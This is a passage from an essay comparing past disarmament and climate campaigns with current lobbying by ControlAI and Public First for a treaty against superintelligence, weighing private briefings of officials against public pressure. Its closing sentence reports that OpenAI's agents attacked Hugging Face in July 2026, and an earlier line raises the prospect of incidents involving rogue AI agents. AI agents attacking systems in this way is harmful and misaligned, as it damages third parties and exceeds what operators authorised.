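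| Nuclear ban, 2007–2017 | Campaign groups working with friendly governments | A binding treaty that 122 countries voted for in July 2017 | Every nuclear-armed state |

The nuclear freeze campaign called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. Reagan opposed the freeze and still won 49 states in 1984.

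Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the White House had nevertheless seen the movement as a threat to congressional support for its weapons programme and to the president's re-election. His account is much better evidence of the movement's influence than the size of the march, because he took part in the White House's discussions.

Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow in 1984 and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987. The freeze movement may have contributed to the change in tone. It is less likely to explain the treaty, since talks on those missiles had begun in 1981, before the movement's peak, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had his own reasons to want a deal.

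The landmine campaign depended on a few sympathetic officials. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban. This took the negotiations away from UN forums where one country could block them. Public sympathy helped too, particularly after Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997. But most signatories could give up mines without much military or commercial loss, and the United States or China would lose more by giving up frontier AI.

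Even a binding treaty can lose members when governments feel less safe. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine convention between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia.

The nuclear ban is a discouraging precedent for a superintelligence treaty. Campaigners won over governments that had no nuclear weapons and so had little to give up. ControlAI hopes that a coalition of countries could use inspections and sanctions to stop others from building superintelligence. The ban's members have never tried anything like that against the nuclear powers, many of which are their trading partners or protectors.

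### Whom to persuade first

Few people decide foreign policy, and campaigners can reach many of them for the cost of some salaries. Public First spent more on Bores alone than ControlAI could plausibly have spent on briefing the whole British Parliament. Private meetings also let politicians ask naive questions without embarrassment. Voters who have never thought about treaties are unlikely to demand one, so somebody has to bring the idea to officials anyway.

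Officials can drop a cause as easily as they took it up, as Labour did with its promise of binding rules. The Conservative Environment Network, one of lgonza's comparison cases, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. A politician who has signed a statement can abandon it without consequence unless voters notice and care. The nuclear freeze campaign worried Reagan's advisers because it might have lost him votes, which private briefings could not have done.

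Public campaigns are expensive, and attention can fade before anything becomes law. Greenpeace's British climate campaign of 2023 collected 223,737 pledges from voters but sent only about 10,000 emails to parliamentary candidates.

The most successful of lgonza's comparison cases combined the two approaches. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a law requiring Britain to cut its carbon emissions. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The campaign had advantages that ControlAI lacks, including well over 100 staff and a public that already accepted that climate change was a problem. But it also paired public pressure with a specific bill, so MPs who wanted to satisfy constituents knew what to vote for.

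Combining the two approaches can also help with timing. Campaigners can't control when a cyberattack or an incident involving a rogue AI agent happens, but they can make sure officials already have a proposal when one does. Burnham's G20 plan may be an example, though only the government's internal papers could confirm this.

### Party labels and inflated claims

A public campaign can make it harder to persuade officials if voters associate the cause with one party. Democrats campaigned against the technology industry in 2026, and Miller and colleagues quote several who see their victory as a mandate to confront it. That may help pass rules in a Democratic House, but a treaty also needs Republican votes in the Senate. Party seems to matter less in private meetings, at least in Britain, where García Martínez found that a politician's party made little difference to how a briefing went.

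Campaigners have tried to avoid this by recruiting from both parties. A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one lead Public First, and both Bannon and Rice signed the superintelligence statement. These efforts may not be enough when the president calls the warnings a hoax.

Both kinds of campaign risk exaggerating their success. Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although seven of its own 17 candidates lost. ControlAI claims to have "proven" that directly engaging democratic institutions works. Few outsiders have checked such claims, and donors have to rely on them when they choose what to fund.

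| Claim of success | What outsiders can confirm | What only the campaign says |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI won over 125 British politicians | Supporters back the statement publicly | About half signed after a briefing |
| ControlAI led to debates in the Lords and hearings in Canada | The debates and hearings took place | They happened because of its work |
| ControlAI's emails won 5 to 10 signatures | Nothing | The whole estimate |
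| Public First helped to elect ten members of Congress | All ten won | Its money made the difference |

García Martínez of ControlAI credits part of the change in Parliament to two things outside its campaign, namely sexualised deepfakes, which made the harms of AI harder for politicians to ignore, and how quickly the technology was improving. She wrote this before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an attack that would have made it easier for any campaigner to get a meeting.
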